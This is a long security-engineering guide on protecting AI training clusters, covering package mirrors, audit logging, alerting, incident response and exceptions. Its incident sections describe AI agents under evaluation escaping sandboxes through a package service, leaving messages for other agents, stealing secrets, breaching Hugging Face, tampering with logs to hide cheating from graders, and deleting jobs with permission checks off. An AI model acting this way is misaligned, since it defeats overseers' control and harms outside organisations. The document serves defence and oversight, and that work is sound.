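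Adding a waiting period to the mirror closes most of that gap. If the mirror offers only releases that are at least three days old, neither the bot nor Alice can get 3.2.1 before PyPI blocks it. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown. Recent versions of the common installation tools pip and uv can apply one on each machine, but a rule on the mirror is stronger because users can override the local setting with a single option.

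Waiting also delays security fixes, so the team needs a quick way to approve urgent ones. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default. If everyone waited, fewer people would install a bad release early enough to notice it, which worries some developers. This problem seems modest, because security researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware without waiting for victims to report it. More importantly, some malware stays hidden for longer than any sensible wait. In 2024 a malicious maintainer put a backdoor into xz Utils, a compression tool used throughout Linux, and nearly five weeks passed before an engineer found it.

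The result of a full provenance check depends on how the attacker published the library. If the attacker uploaded 3.2.1 from a laptop with the stolen token, the release has no provenance from the project's normal build, and a policy that requires such provenance rejects it. If the attacker took over the project's build, the provenance is valid and the release passes. Many packages have never had provenance, so a team can't yet require it for all of them, but it can reject a new version that lacks provenance when earlier versions had it.

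The company's own provenance doesn't stop the malware. If the malicious version, 3.2.1, is in the lock file, even a correctly working build system will build and sign an image that contains it, and the admission check will accept the image. But the provenance record lets the security team find every affected image with one search instead of opening hundreds of images.

The best arrangement combines pinned hashes for stability, a wait of several days before adopting new versions, and provenance checks where projects support them. A team that can do only one of these immediately should pin hashes, since that requires no new infrastructure.

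### Attacks that reached AI developers in 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it after an exploited copy of Trivy, a security scanner, had exposed a publishing token. Security scanners are dependencies too, and they often have broad access. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, the malware collected cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets and database passwords, among other things. People downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, and PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were taking the newest version automatically. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports an earlier outside count that gave much lower figures for downloads and for how long the versions were available, but PyPI's figures are probably better because it runs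 the package index. The same count found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had no version limit that would have kept the malware out.

A week later, attackers took over the account of a lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week, and published malicious versions. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports that an automated workflow downloaded and ran one of them on 31 March. The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, and anyone who stole the certificate could have made malware look like genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It traced the incident to the workflow's use of a floating tag instead of a fixed commit, and to the lack of a minimum age for new packages. The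 workflow also gave outside code access to a signing certificate. SLSA's level 3 is meant to prevent such access to the keys that sign provenance.

OpenAI then sped up its work on waiting periods, on software to validate the provenance of new packages and on protecting the credentials in its build pipelines. It had not finished by 11 May, six weeks after the Axios attack, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, in about six minutes. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), two employees' devices, which had not yet received the new settings, installed the malware. The malware took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's applications, so the company had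 to replace its certificates again.

This is a strong argument for enforcing a waiting period on a mirror that every device must use, because a central rule doesn't depend on each laptop's settings. OpenAI found no evidence in either incident that the attackers had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, and neither post describes any effect on a training cluster.

The TanStack attack also shows that provenance alone is not enough to trust a package. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains that the attacker tampered with a shared build cache, stole a token from a running build and published through the project's own trusted build identity. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Affected by Supply Chain Attack Involving Malicious TanStack Packages* adds that the malware could reportedly create valid SLSA level 3 attestations. Level 3 requires that builds cannot influence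 one another, but in this case one did. A signature check cannot detect that failure, so a company that relies on provenance also has to decide which build platforms and configurations to trust.

The malware looked for Kubernetes service account tokens and sent what it found through a public messaging app's file service. An egress allowlist containing only the mirror would have blocked that transfer from a build machine.

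The same wave of attacks hit Mistral, a French AI developer. According to Mistral (2026), the attack involved one developer's device and led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to call its models, but did not affect the company's infrastructure. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the malicious Python version, 2.4.6, had no matching commit or release run and bypassed the normal release process. A provenance check could therefore have detected this version.

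The table compares the releases, assuming that nobody updated a lock file while the malicious version was available.

| Malicious release | How long people could get it | Pinned hashes | Three-day wait | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Stops it | Stops it | Little use, as the project adopted trusted publishing only afterwards |
| Axios | A few hours | Stops it | Stops it | Works only if earlier versions had provenance |
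| TanStack | Less than 5 hours until the advisory | Stops it | Stops it | Fails |
| Mistral's Python package | About 3 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reports that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training runs, contained code for stealing credentials. The maintainers announced this on 30 April and had not published a cause when they updated the notice in May. They told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every credential the software might have exposed and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. Following this advice on a large cluster could mean stopping a training run.

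### Protecting the package mirror

Nearly every image on the cluster contains files from the package mirror, so anyone who can change those files may be able to run code on every node. The mirror is also one of the few services that both the most trusted builds and the least trusted sandboxes use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used the company's internal package service to get past the network restrictions. Administrators should therefore protect the mirror as strictly as the API server, although many companies first set it up to speed up downloads.

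Pinned hashes limit what an intruder on the mirror can do, because installation fails if someone alters a file whose hash is already in a lock file. But many teams create their lock files by requesting the newest version from the mirror, which then supplies both the file and its hash. If an intruder has already altered the file, the lock file will contain the altered file's hash. The tool that updates lock files should compare each hash with the one in the public index.

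Separate mirrors keep an intruder in one part of the cluster from affecting the rest. A sensible setup has one mirror for the build system and another for sandboxes that run model-generated code. Training jobs need neither, because their images already contain every package they use. A single intake service fetches new packages, applies the waiting period and copies approved files to both mirrors, and neither mirror can send anything back. If a model takes over the sandbox mirror, it can tamper with the packages in other sandboxes but not with the image for the next training run. This setup requires extra storage and a second server to patch.

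Jobs should have read-only access to the mirror and should not be able to trigger fetches, since that would let them influence what it stores. Only the intake service should be able to add files, and nobody should be able to replace an existing version.

If every workload has its own short-lived credential, the mirror's logs show which job downloaded what, so the team can list the affected jobs within minutes of learning about an attack like the one on PyTorch Lightning. Administrators can also limit each job to the packages in its own lock file and cut off one misbehaving sandbox without stopping other builds. With a shared credential, they would have to disconnect every workload to remove an intruder.

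A mirror that combines internal and public packages may also serve an outsider's package if the outsider registers an internal package's name on the public index. PyTorch had this problem in December 2022, when its test releases installed a malicious package from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own package of the same name. The mirror should reserve all internal names and never look them up on the public index.

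A team can test most of these rules by using an ordinary job to try to upload a harmless file, replace an existing version, download a release published that morning and request a package by an internal name that exists only on the public index. All four attempts should fail. The team should also change one byte of a package on a test copy of the mirror and start a build, which should stop with a hash error.

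## Detecting a breach and stopping the work

Any of the preventive controls can fail unnoticed, so a developer needs records of what happened on the cluster, alerts that reach someone who can act on them, and an agreed way to stop a job. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's alerts gave it a chance to stop a breach two weeks before its models broke into another company, but its staff let the work continue.

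### What to record

An investigation of a suspicious job usually starts with the Kubernetes audit log, which lists requests to the API server. Each entry shows who made the request, from which address, what they asked for and whether the server allowed it. A self-managed cluster writes no audit log until an administrator supplies a policy like this one:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
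omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Metadata            # keep secrets and tokens out of the log
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "configmaps", "serviceaccounts/token"]
- level: RequestResponse     # full text of permission changes
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
  resources:
  - group: "rbac.authorization.k8s.io"
- level: Request             # what each new workload asked for
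  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["pods"]
  - group: "batch"
    resources: ["jobs"]
- level: Metadata            # a short entry for everything else
```

The API server applies the first rule that matches. The rule for secrets comes first so that no later rule can copy their contents into the log, where many more people could read them.

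The audit log covers only part of what happens on a cluster. It shows that someone opened a shell in a container, for instance, but not what they typed there. Other records fill the gaps:

| Record | Question it helps answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes audit log | Which identity created, changed or deleted this job? | Activity inside containers; requests sent directly to a node's kubelet |
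| Identity events, such as logins and new tokens | Which credential did the intruder use, and how did they get it? | Use of a stolen token at a service that keeps no log |
| Network flows | Which machines did this one contact, and how much did it send? | The contents; the final destination if a shared service relays the traffic |
| Host sensors | Which program did this, and did it get out of its container? | Anything that happens after an intruder disables the sensor |
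| Build and image records | Which code was the job running, and where else is it running? | Code that the job loaded after it started |
| Model transcripts | What was the model trying to do? | Reasoning that the model did not write out |

The records are much more useful if investigators can match entries across them. A network log might show only that address 10.8.3.41 scanned other machines at 02:10. Pods reuse addresses, so each entry should include the pod's unique ID. Every system should also use the same clock. Investigators can then trace the scan to a pod, the pod to a job, and the job to the person or evaluation that started it.

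In the July incident, an agent replaced a trusted test image in the internal package service's cache with one of its own, and any new test container could have run it. According to OpenAI's incident report, investigators found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the replacement. A developer can be confident that no other workload did so only if it logs the digest of every image each node downloads.

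### Keeping the records out of the workload's reach

An intruder with root on a node can edit any log stored there. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to switch sensors off or send false readings, depending on what the credentials permit.

OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to keep the automated grader from detecting cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

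Nodes should send their records within seconds to a separate account that the cluster's administrators do not control. Each node's credential should let it add entries but not read, change or delete them. A retention lock on the storage can stop even the account's administrators from deleting entries early. An intruder can still stop a node from sending records, so a sensor that stops reporting should trigger an alert. Records made outside the node, such as the cloud provider's flow logs, help investigators recognise false entries.

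A setting that turns off a control should leave its logging on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its data vendors' traffic without the classifiers that block biological weapons content. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nothing reached human review for almost a year.

Developers should probably keep these records for at least a year. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, 91 days before the company linked the Hugging Face breach to its models. A 90-day retention period, which is common, would have deleted the record of that write one day before the company made the link.

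Anthropic needed even older records. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said Anthropic had failed to fully answer some questions, including whether these were the only incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged, and found no other case as serious. It could not have run that search if it had kept only a sample of its transcripts.

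### What OpenAI's responders decided in June and July 2026

Models under evaluation at OpenAI reached the internet through an internal package service that they were allowed to use. Most were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Around 26 May, an internal team had already seen an agent leaving messages for other agents on the service, and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access.

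On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents had obtained administrator rights on the service the day before.

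The agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, blocked the functions they knew the agents had exploited and removed the shared credential from new workloads.

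OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The repairs had closed the known route to administrator rights, but the agents found other flaws in the same service. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's timeline of key events lists no alert at OpenAI from 6 to 18 July, even though its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. Workloads that should have no internet access rarely attempt outbound connections, so any such attempt should trigger an immediate alert.

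Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, the monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related calls:

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials that give them access to the 956 secrets |
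| 15:59 | Agents gain root on a node |
| 16:35 | Agents create a privileged pod |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and the agents did most of that day's damage inside OpenAI in the last three of those hours. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

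OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had also focused on internal coding agents rather than research workloads. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

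That estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident. It also doesn't address the decision on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to the right evaluation and let the run continue. Better detection would not have changed that decision unless the rules for stopping a run had also changed.

### New sensors, tripwires and a way to halt evaluations

OpenAI's plan of action lists its monitoring improvements under "Changes made", although it describes most of them as still in progress. OpenAI is establishing a common baseline of logging for identity, network and control-plane activity in all its research environments. The control plane is the API server and the other components that run a cluster. A common baseline prevents an investigation from stopping because a cluster kept no useful records.

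OpenAI is also deploying more host sensors to detect unusual workloads and privilege escalation. On a training cluster, these sensors need high privileges on nodes that hold weights, so administrators should review the sensor code as carefully as the GPU driver's. Administrators should also measure how much each sensor slows training, since one slow node can delay the whole run.

Tripwires are fake resources that no legitimate job has any reason to use. A team can create a cloud key with no permissions, store it as a secret in each namespace and set an alert for any attempt to log in with it. OpenAI's agents tried any credentials they found, so a fake key would probably have exposed the agents quickly. Tripwires cause few false alarms, but they work only if the intruder uses one.

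Automated probes attempt forbidden actions on a schedule. A probe might try to create a privileged pod every hour, then check that the API server rejected the request and that an alert arrived. The alert check matters because a broken alert pipeline otherwise looks the same as a period with no attacks.

OpenAI was still developing the tool most relevant to the July delays, one that would halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or test. Without it, OpenAI did not report that it had shut down all workloads using the affected family of models until 23 July, and on 29 July it found another checkpoint from that family still in use. Such a tool can stop only the jobs it can find, so an admission policy should reject any job without labels for its model, checkpoint, evaluation and owner.

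### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI now uses models and smaller detectors to monitor its models' actions and written reasoning. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to slower automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

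An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively rule it a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue.

If this rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, the teams would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents stole the credentials. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitoring models, and that alert came from a separate security tool. The rule should cover alerts from both. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page.

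Sending an alert could take half an hour, and assessing it another half hour. A one-hour response is too slow to stop someone from copying 2 terabytes of weights at 10 gigabits per second, but fast enough at 1 gigabit per second. Administrators should therefore set the bandwidth limit and the response time together.

Anthropic's new classifier for its cybersecurity tests blocks a model's action before it runs if it detects that the model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly connected to the internet. It also ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocking suits tests because a false alarm ends only one attempt at a task. In reinforcement learning, however, a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic wrote that it had modified the training version to avoid this incentive, but did not explain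 how.

A deadline can also tempt people to dismiss an alert as false so they can keep working. Anthropic found a similar problem after automated monitors flagged defective training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A response team should likewise require a written reason for each alert it clears and have someone else check a sample every week.

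### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though this varies considerably between workloads. A cluster that uses half its compute for monitored inference would therefore need about 10% more in total. OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers all use with tools.

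Checking only a sample takes far fewer resources. ai.rud.is lists the rates Anthropic gave in August for reviewing internal traffic after the fact. One monitor reviewed every completion by common agent tools. The other rates were 25% of the more consequential coding actions, 0.2% of other tool use and 0.02% of everything else. About 50 cases a week reached human reviewers.

If a monitor samples each exchange independently at 0.2%, it has an 86% chance of catching at least one of a misbehaving agent's 1,000 exchanges. If the agent causes all the harm in a single exchange, the chance of catching that exchange is 0.2%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to learn about a model's habits, but it would probably miss a single destructive command. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic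 sampled at 0.2%.

On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on frontier models. It had also added host monitoring so that it could see unexpected behaviour as it happened.

### An agent nobody was monitoring

Monitoring can miss AI agents when it depends on who starts the work, as it did when an agent deleted jobs at Anthropic. The employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitors, and the sub-agents that ran with permission checks switched off were also unmonitored.

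An audit log would show which identity deleted which jobs and when, but only the transcript could help settle whether the sub-agent meant to delete just its own jobs, as Anthropic believes.

Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the agent from bypassing the permission checks. But the company, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, says monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI analyse them, but thezvi judges the company not very close to achieving this and its other planned safeguards.

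Enforcing monitoring at the cluster level would be safer than enabling it for each employee. The API server could reject any agent request, including those from sub-agents, that doesn't come through a gateway that records the transcript. The security team could also set an alert for any identity that deletes more than, say, 20 jobs in a minute, and have the gateway block further deletions until a person approves them.

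This kind of accident will probably become more common as agents gain access. Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

### Who may stop a run, and how

The person on call should be able to pause any evaluation or training run without asking its owner. The owner can explain what the job was meant to do, but should not be able to veto the pause, because the owner has a deadline to meet. Restarting a job should require more people than pausing it. OpenAI plans to define who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration, but had not finished doing so when it published its incident report.

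On a Kubernetes cluster, the responder could work in this order:

1. Block the job's traffic at a firewall outside the node, including its connections to shared services.
2. Mark the node so that the scheduler places no new pods there.
3. Copy the node's memory and disk, and save the job's description and logs.
4. Suspend the job, which makes Kubernetes delete its running pods. If the responder deleted only the pods, the job would create new ones.
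5. Search for other jobs that use the same model, image or credentials, and stop those too.

If blocking the traffic fails and the job is attacking someone outside the company, the responder should shut the job down immediately and accept the loss of evidence. Large training runs need a separate plan, because stopping them abruptly can lose hours of work. The training team can prepare a command that saves a checkpoint and then stops the run, with a time limit in case a compromised job ignores the command.

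### Revoking credentials and preserving evidence

Responders should first disable whatever lets an intruder create new credentials. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found that key in the service's cache and used it to make themselves administrators again. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but deleting accounts does not stop someone who has the signing key. Replacing the key and making the service reject the old one invalidates every token signed with the old key, including forged ones.

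Responders should next remove the accounts, trust rules and long-lived tokens that the intruder created. On 9 July, agents had obtained tokens that lasted a year, though without administrator rights. Responders should then replace every secret the intruder could have read, even if there is no evidence that it was used. At OpenAI, that meant at least the 956 secrets. A list of which services use each secret can cut this work from days to hours, because the team doesn't have to find out what each replacement breaks.

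Responders should make these changes from a machine that never had contact with the affected cluster. Otherwise an intruder may capture the new credentials as they arrive. If the intruder took credentials belonging to other companies, those companies need to know immediately, even if the investigation is incomplete.

Investigators also need a copy of the model. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. The team should save the prompts, tool settings and transcripts with the checkpoint, since the model may behave differently in another setup. It should copy compromised machines before rebuilding them, and save any material held in outside accounts before asking for its removal. The files that connected OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's came from an outside account.

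### When to resume

OpenAI restarted work on 7 July after fixing the known problem and replacing the affected service, but responders had failed to establish whether the agents could reach the same goal by another route. Before resuming, a team should be able to explain how the intruder got in, what it reached and why each step would now fail. It should also have replaced the exposed credentials, rebuilt affected machines from clean images and confirmed that the missed signals now trigger alerts.

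The team should then give a model the same goal in an isolated copy of the environment and see whether it finds another way. This test needs a long run. OpenAI has written that earlier models stopped when they reached a sandbox's limits, while a newer one built for long tasks often kept trying.

After the July incident, OpenAI approved workloads one at a time, with conditions on their environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It kept ExploitGym disabled and did not automatically approve lower-risk cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also restarted in stages, and by the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning. It kept some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them by hand or install an updated classifier.

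## Introducing the controls while research continues

A developer usually has to add these controls to a cluster that is already in use, where each new rule can break somebody's workload. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped other work to do this in 2026.

### An order of work

The order below is general engineering practice. Each step supplies something that the next one needs.

| Step | What it supplies | When to move on |
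|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of clusters, weight stores, shared services and their owners | Everything on the cloud bill has an owner |
| Identity | A separate identity for each person, service and job | No two teams share a credential that can reach weights |
| Logging | A record of ordinary use, from which to write rules | The record covers one large training run from start to finish |
| Observe-only rules | A list of the jobs that each rule would break | Every remaining violation has a fix or an exception |
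| Enforcement | A new route that works for every job | The rule is in force in every namespace |
| Removal of old routes | A cluster with no way around the rules | Attempts to use the old routes fail |

An inventory built from bills, network records and the API servers' lists is more reliable than a survey, because people forget what they set up two years ago. It should include test environments, even those that outside partners run. Anthropic carried out a large hardening effort in the spring of 2026 and later admitted that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those hosted by third parties. Its models gained unauthorised access to real systems from one of those third-party environments.

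Each job gets its own identity before traffic logging begins, because a team that records a month of traffic under a shared credential can only write one allowlist for everybody. The team then has to record the traffic again once the jobs have separate identities.

Observe-only rules show what a rule would block while still letting it through. Kubernetes admission policies support this directly. An administrator who wants to require images from the internal registry could attach the policy like this:

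```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: internal-images-observe
spec:
  policyName: internal-images-only
  validationActions: ["Warn", "Audit"]
```

The API server admits the job, warns the researcher and records the violation in the audit log. Changing the last line to `["Deny", "Audit"]` enforces the policy. RBAC has no mode that warns without blocking, so administrators have to compare the permissions each identity holds with those the audit log shows it using. They can also issue short-lived credentials alongside the old keys and watch who still uses the old keys.

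Suppose researchers submit 2,000 jobs a week and enforcing a new rule immediately would block 3% of them, or 60 jobs. If the rule only issues warnings at first, the team can see why those jobs would fail. If five common causes account for 50 of the 60, the team can fix those, help the owners of the other ten jobs individually and then enforce the rule with few complaints. The warning period needs an end date because the rule won't stop an intruder until the team enforces it.

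Administrators should enforce one rule at a time, so that when a job fails, everyone knows which rule to suspect. New namespaces can start with all the rules. A large run already under way can have a temporary exception until its next planned restart. Someone on call should be able to relax a single rule for a single namespace. Otherwise, an engineer may respond to the first serious failure by switching the rule off everywhere.

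Teams tend to skip the last step, removing the old access routes, because by then everything works. If the old administrator key still opens the checkpoint store, an intruder can bypass the new approval system. Anthropic's results in 2026 included retiring legacy configurations and shared internal services, and OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Before deleting an old route, a team can disable it for an hour during working hours and see who complains, which engineers call a scream test. It should then leave the route disabled for longer than the longest gap between legitimate uses, because a key needed only for a quarterly backup will look abandoned after a month.

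### Reasons to start elsewhere

The main objection to this order is that outbound traffic stays open for months while the team makes lists. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI instead began by stopping frontier model inference on its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. This is the right order during a breach, and arguably for any cluster where a very capable model runs code, because waiting could do more harm than breaking jobs.

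Some measures don't depend on any others, so there is no reason to delay them. In the first week, a team can pin packages by hash, hand out hardware keys, take the API server off the public internet and set a generous bandwidth limit.

Another option is to build a new environment with every rule in force and move workloads into it. This avoids having to untangle the old cluster's permissions, and it shows which jobs are no longer needed, because nobody bothers to move them. If the developer moves a tenth of the work at a time and adds the freed machines to the new environment after each move, it needs only about 10% extra capacity.

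OpenAI used this approach for Astra and moved safety and alignment workloads first. This order makes practical sense because, if product training moved first, the company would have a more capable model before the people who study its behaviour could resume their work.

For most clusters, it seems best to block outbound traffic from model-generated code on the first day, take the easy measures in the first week, and introduce the rest in the longer order.

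### How to run an exception

Some research will not fit the rules. OpenAI called research infrastructure a unique security challenge, partly because the work on it is so diverse, and accepted exceptions in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic set out to reduce its own exceptions. A company can do both by granting an exception and then building a supported way to do the same work without it.

Every exception, like every entry on the outbound allowlist, needs a reason, an owner and an expiry date. It also needs a compensating control, which is the hardest part to get right because it has to reduce the same risk that the exception creates. Extra logging is a popular choice, but it often doesn't reduce that risk.

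| Exception | A control that compensates | A control that does little |
|---|---|---|
| Host networking for a training job | A node of its own, with a firewall outside it | A Kubernetes network policy, which commonly does not apply to such pods |
| A permanent key for an outside service | A proxy that holds the key and limits the requests | A yearly reminder to replace the key |
| An unreviewed image | An account that cannot read weights | A scan for known flaws |
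| Access to a public website | A separate environment without weights | A weekly review of traffic, when a copy of the weights may take half an hour |

Suppose Alice, the researcher from the earlier examples, needs a privileged pod for two weeks to find out why the network between accelerators is slow. Her exception could apply to one node, exclude every account that can read unreleased weights and end on a fixed date. The administrators should store it in the same repository as the admission policy, so that the system that applies the policy also removes the exception on that date. If the exception is recorded only in a spreadsheet, someone has to check the spreadsheet and remove the exception by hand.

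The number of security exceptions open at any time depends on how often they are renewed. It is roughly the number granted per week multiplied by the average number of weeks each lasts. If approvers grant ten a week for 90 days and renew none, about 130 are open. If they renew half at each expiry, the average life doubles and about 260 are open. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. If approvers renewed exceptions at that rate, a 90-day exception would last three and a half years on average, and more than 1,800 would be open. Approvers will probably be stricter than that, but a limit on renewals is still sensible. After the second renewal, a senior manager could be required to either accept the risk in writing or pay for a permanent fix.

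Leadership should see the number of exceptions every month, along with the age of the oldest, how many are past their expiry date and how many involve model weights. The total can mislead because one exception with a wildcard may cover 10,000 jobs, while 50 narrow ones cover only 50 jobs in total. If many teams ask for the same exception, the rule is probably wrong, and changing it is more honest than repeatedly approving the same request.

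A developer with a long queue of exception requests may want to automate the easy decisions. Anthropic has done something similar with its security reviews of new projects, where teams may approve their own launch if Claude rates the risk as low enough. It allowed this only after gaining confidence that Claude assessed risk accurately. The same sequence would suit exceptions. A model would first rate a few hundred requests while people still decide them, and the developer would compare the results before automating only the lowest-risk category.

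The count also misses exceptions that nobody requested. In August 2026, Anthropic was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new standard. Observe-only checks that keep running after enforcement starts can find such cases.

### Anthropic's hardening effort

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team directed the whole company to focus on hardening its defences, ahead of other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was now worth stealing, agents were working inside the company on a scale that its access controls and monitoring had not been designed for, and it kept adding new infrastructure.

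Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

If all 150 engineers worked on this full-time for three months, they put in about 37 years of engineering time. Anthropic did not say how long each person stayed, and some of that time went to reliability and privacy. Still, the estimate helps explain why a security team of ordinary size cannot do this alongside its regular work.

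Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date, because a team that wants its engineers back has a reason to finish the work. The team also has a reason to declare the work finished early, so someone outside the team should check. Anthropic described its criteria as strict but did not include them in its account, so outsiders cannot judge how much "most teams had met these" means.

The same month, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which its models train, for roughly a month. The main purpose was to stop models from learning to cheat, but the method would work for security controls too. People had been adding environments faster than the company could vet them, so without a freeze the backlog would have kept growing. Anthropic wrote a specification that every environment had to meet and rebuilt its review process. It flagged over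 10% of the environments in use and required each one to be repaired and pass review again before it could enter another training run.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026. In its August post, it reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while the company trained and tested smaller models to see whether the safeguards worked.

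Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had also concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that committed it to pausing at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

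| Date in 2026 | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI stops research runs that can execute code or use internet tools, and begins the two-week pause |
| 18 August | The largest planned run is still on hold, and many Astra workloads are waiting to move to stricter environments |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large paused run |
| September, after the DNS incident on the 20th | OpenAI pauses training again and stops all inference for its most capable models |
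| 1 October | Training resumes without internet access |

OpenAI paused training a second time because a model in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, sees the incident as a sign that the August improvements were not enough. OpenAI said training would stay paused until it had confirmed the fix and tested further with simulated attacks.

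BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that these tests led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had removed the root cause from the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A cluster with every available update would still have had the flaw, which is another reason to test the boundary itself before restarting.

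BNN Bloomberg's report does not say whether every workload that was waiting in August has resumed. OpenAI has continued the work since, and on 2 November it announced that it was preparing another internal security sprint, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack its defences.

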